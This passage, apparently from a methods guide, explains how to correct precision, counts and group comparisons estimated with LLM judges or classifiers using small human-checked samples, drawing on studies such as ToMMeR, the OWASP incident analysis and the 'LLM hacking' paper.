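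precision ≈ (average of f over the N records) − (average of f − Y over the n records)

The second average is the judge's error. It is positive if the judge is too lenient and negative if it is too strict. The 95% margin is

1.96 √(s²(f − Y)/n + s²(f)/N)

where s² is the variance of the quantity in brackets.

In the running example, suppose the lenient judge scores 10,000 records and accepts 42.5% of them. A person checks another 200 and finds 39 correct. The judge accepts 48 of the 161 false records and rejects 2 of the 39 correct ones, so its average error is (48 − 2)/200, or 23 percentage points. The corrected precision is 42.5% − 23% = 19.5%. The table adds a stricter judge, which accepts 5% of the false records.

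| | Lenient judge | Stricter judge | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average on 10,000 records | 42.5% | 22.4% | – |
| Judge's average error on 200 records | 23.0 points | 3.0 points | – |
| Estimated precision | 19.5% | 19.4% | 19.5% |
| 95% margin | ±6.2 points | ±3.2 points | ±5.5 points |

With the stricter judge, the 200 human checks give an estimate about as precise as 600 checks would without a judge. The lenient judge makes the estimate less precise than using no judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance formula for yes/no judges that explains why. The variance of f − Y is the share of records on which judge and person disagree, minus the square of the average error. For the lenient judge, that is 0.25 − 0.23² = 0.197, which is more than the variance of the person's verdicts, 0.157.

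*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that prevents this loss by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight in both averages. A weight of 0 leaves the judge out, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with the best weight its variance is never higher than that of the estimate from the human sample alone. For the lenient judge, the best weight is about 0.41, which gives a margin of 4.7 points.

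According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), using a judge reduces the number of human checks needed by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in people's verdicts that the judge's verdicts explain. R² is 0.27 for the lenient judge and 0.73 for the stricter one. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Arawjo recommends using a judge only if its squared correlation with people's scores is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

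The correction is valid even if the judge is flawed, because the human-checked records are a random sample from the same output. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with deliberately bad judges. In one experiment all the judges were lenient, in another the correlation between their errors was raised from about 0.16 to 0.82, and in a third they all failed together on about 8% of the cases. The intervals remained valid in all three, since judge quality affects only how many human labels the method needs.

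Correcting the judge's total with human labels from a different dataset can make the estimate worse. Suppose the owner measures the lenient judge's error on the test set's output because people have already annotated it. There the judge accepts 93.7% of records when 97.9% are correct, so it looks 4.3 points too strict. Applying that correction to the corpus raises the precision estimate from 42.5% to 46.8%, when the true precision is 19.3%. The owner also shouldn't tune the judge's prompt on the records used to measure its error, just as nobody should tune an extractor on its test set.

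### ToMMeR

Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025), in *ToMMeR*, applied this method to a small add-on for language models that marks every mention of an entity in a text. On 13 benchmarks, the add-on found 92.6% of the labelled mentions, but its precision was 23.2%. Most of these benchmarks label only certain types of entity, so a mention of any other type counts as a false positive.

To estimate how many of the extra mentions were real, Morand and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge 10,000 marked phrases sampled from two of the benchmarks, MultiNERD (encyclopedia and news text) and GENIA (abstracts on molecular biology). Five computer scientists judged some of the phrases without seeing the model's verdicts.

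| | MultiNERD | GENIA |
|---|---|---|
| Precision against the benchmark's reference | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| Precision according to the LLM judge | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| Phrases that people checked | 1,200 | 600 |
| Accepted only by the judge | 63 | 80 |
| Accepted only by the person | 39 | 49 |
| Judge's average error | 2.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Corrected precision | 90.8 ± 2% | 87.1 ± 5% |

The paper gives the judge's figure for GENIA as 92.3% in its tables and 90.3% in its text. The tables are right, because the judge's average error is (80 − 49)/600 = 5.17 points, and 92.3 − 5.17 = 87.13.

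The corrected figure for GENIA is still doubtful. The published disagreements and Cohen's kappa imply that the judge accepted 85.7% of the 600 sampled phrases and people accepted 80.5%. If the 600 were a random sample of the phrases used to calculate the 92.3% figure, the judge's share would normally be within about two points of that figure. The precision on GENIA could therefore be closer to 80% than to 87%. For MultiNERD, the judge's share in the sample matches its overall share.

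Either way, the corrected precision is far above 23.2%, but much of the gap comes from a changed definition of an entity. Under the judge's prompt, an entity was anything "that exists as itself", including abstractions, tables and numbers, and the prompt's example of a valid mention is "second husband". The people followed the same instructions, so the correction accounts for the judge's mistakes in applying this definition but doesn't test whether the definition suits a user. Someone who wants a list of companies would have to discard most of these mentions.

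The broader definition also lowers recall. ToMMeR's recall was 71.1% on MultiNERD and 68.4% on GENIA when measured against the phrases the judge accepted, compared with 98.6% and 95.7% against the original references. The paper's abstract reports 93% recall and an estimated 90% precision, but no single definition of an entity gives both figures.

### Correcting a count

Many users want to know how often something occurs. If an extractor returns C records, the corrected count is C × precision / recall. In the running example this is 24,650 × 0.193/0.95, or about 5,000, which is the true number of pairs. The correction is much less certain when precision and recall vary between categories and their estimates come from few records.

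Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 reports of security incidents and other AI harms into 20 categories. They wanted to compare the incident counts with experts' ranking of risks. When people checked the labels, precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that models search. The raw counts alone would not have revealed this difference.

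Lambros and Wilson corrected each count with a statistical model that carried the uncertainty in precision and recall into the result. Many categories could then occupy any of ten or more positions in the ranking. Large upward corrections can only come from low recall, since correcting for low precision lowers a count, but they write that low precision causes them.

Some errors could not be corrected. All 323 of their hand checks of precision came from software vulnerability databases, so the model had to use an assumed precision for the 342 reports of wider social harms. In a later comparison, one classifier never predicted "out of scope", although about 38% of the incidents in the human-labelled set belonged in that category. They point out that correcting for recall can't recover a category that the classifier never predicts.

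The threshold at which a model's probability becomes a label can also change a total. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, counted appeals to 19 values, such as security and achievement, in 14,569 sentences from news and party manifestos that experts had labelled. With the default threshold of 0.5, their classifier undercounted appeals by 39%. With the threshold that gave the best F1, it overcounted them by 28%, because F1 doesn't count sentences that are correctly left unlabelled, which favours labelling generously when a value is rare. They then set the threshold for each value so that the classifier applied the label as often as the experts had on separate validation data. That brought the total within 1% of the experts' count at practically the same F1, but the totals for single languages were still off by an average of 16.5%.

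Gemma-2-9B, a small language model that answered directly, did worse. Its totals were between 54% too low and 86% too high, depending on the setup.

Comparisons between groups need a separate correction. If a classifier has recall r and false positive rate f in both groups, the measured difference between them is, on average, the true difference multiplied by r − f. Yeste and Rosso give an example in which a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. With a recall of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the classifier labels 11.3% and 7.7% of sentences as containing the value, so the difference shrinks from 8 percentage points to 3.6.

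The extractor in the running example preserves 93% of the difference between two rates (0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93), but it distorts their ratio. If 1% of one hospital's passages contain a pair and 2% of another's do, it returns records from 2.9% and 3.9% of them, so a side effect rate that is twice as high looks only about a third higher.

Reversing the formula could correct each group's count, but this assumes equal error rates in all groups. Yeste and Rosso's classifier made more false positives in manifestos than in news for the values that manifestos mention more, so the standard correction inflated the differences between manifestos and news by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9. Prediction-powered inference, which estimates the error separately in each group, worked better. It detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for plain counts.

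### False findings from accurate labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Each test compared two groups of texts, once with human labels and once with a model's labels, and they treated the human result as correct.

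Labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed and reversed another 4%. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for these two kinds of case, which gives an overall risk of 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the smallest models. Random labels would have a risk of 53%.

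More accurate labels lowered the risk but didn't remove it. On one task, a model with an F1 of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. This can happen when error rates differ between the groups being compared. Suppose two hospitals each have 10,000 notes, and 10% of the notes in each mention a side effect. A model finds all of these but has a false positive rate of 1% at the first hospital and 3% at the second, perhaps because the second uses a different template. It labels 98.2% of the notes correctly, yet its labels give rates of 10.9% and 12.7%, a highly significant difference. With 1,000 notes per hospital, the difference would not be significant, so a larger corpus makes this false finding more likely.

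Arawjo found that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people. For many measures of agreement, the risk in Arawjo's simulations was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

The 31% shouldn't be read as the error rate of published research. Mistakes were most common when results were near the significance threshold, where a second set of human labels might also have changed the conclusion. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably label more accurately. But increasing the size of the Llama models from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered their risk by only five points, and changing the prompt made very little difference on average.

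Baumann and colleagues also tried two correction methods that, like prediction-powered inference, combine many model labels with a few human ones. Both greatly reduced false positives, one of them to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But they raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing the two kinds of label without correction. Part of that increase arises because the corrected intervals are wider, to account for uncertainty in the model labels. The uncorrected analysis treats every model label as certain, so it finds more differences significant, whether real or false.

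### Using people alone

On average, dropping the model labels worked best in that study. With 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of the tests on groups without a difference gave a false positive, compared with 30% to 40% for the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model.

The guarantee that a well-weighted judge never makes an estimate worse doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the best weight, and in practice people have to estimate the weight from the same few human labels. Yeste and Rosso's per-group correction did worse than plain counts when it had only 50 annotated documents for nine languages. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which corrects for the judge's error rates in a different way, also finds that a corrected judge beats human checks alone only for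 some combinations of those rates and the true precision.

A model can improve detection when more documents are annotated. Using all 523 annotated documents, Yeste and Rosso detected 74% of the clear differences between languages with the human labels alone and 86% when they added the classifier.

When only one precision figure is needed, the choice depends mostly on how long a human check takes. The stricter judge in the running example saves about 400 checks. At the speed of the Luxembourgish annotators, those checks would take five hours, which may be less than the time needed to set up and test the judge. If an expert needs 20 minutes to check each record against a long contract, they would take more than 130 hours.
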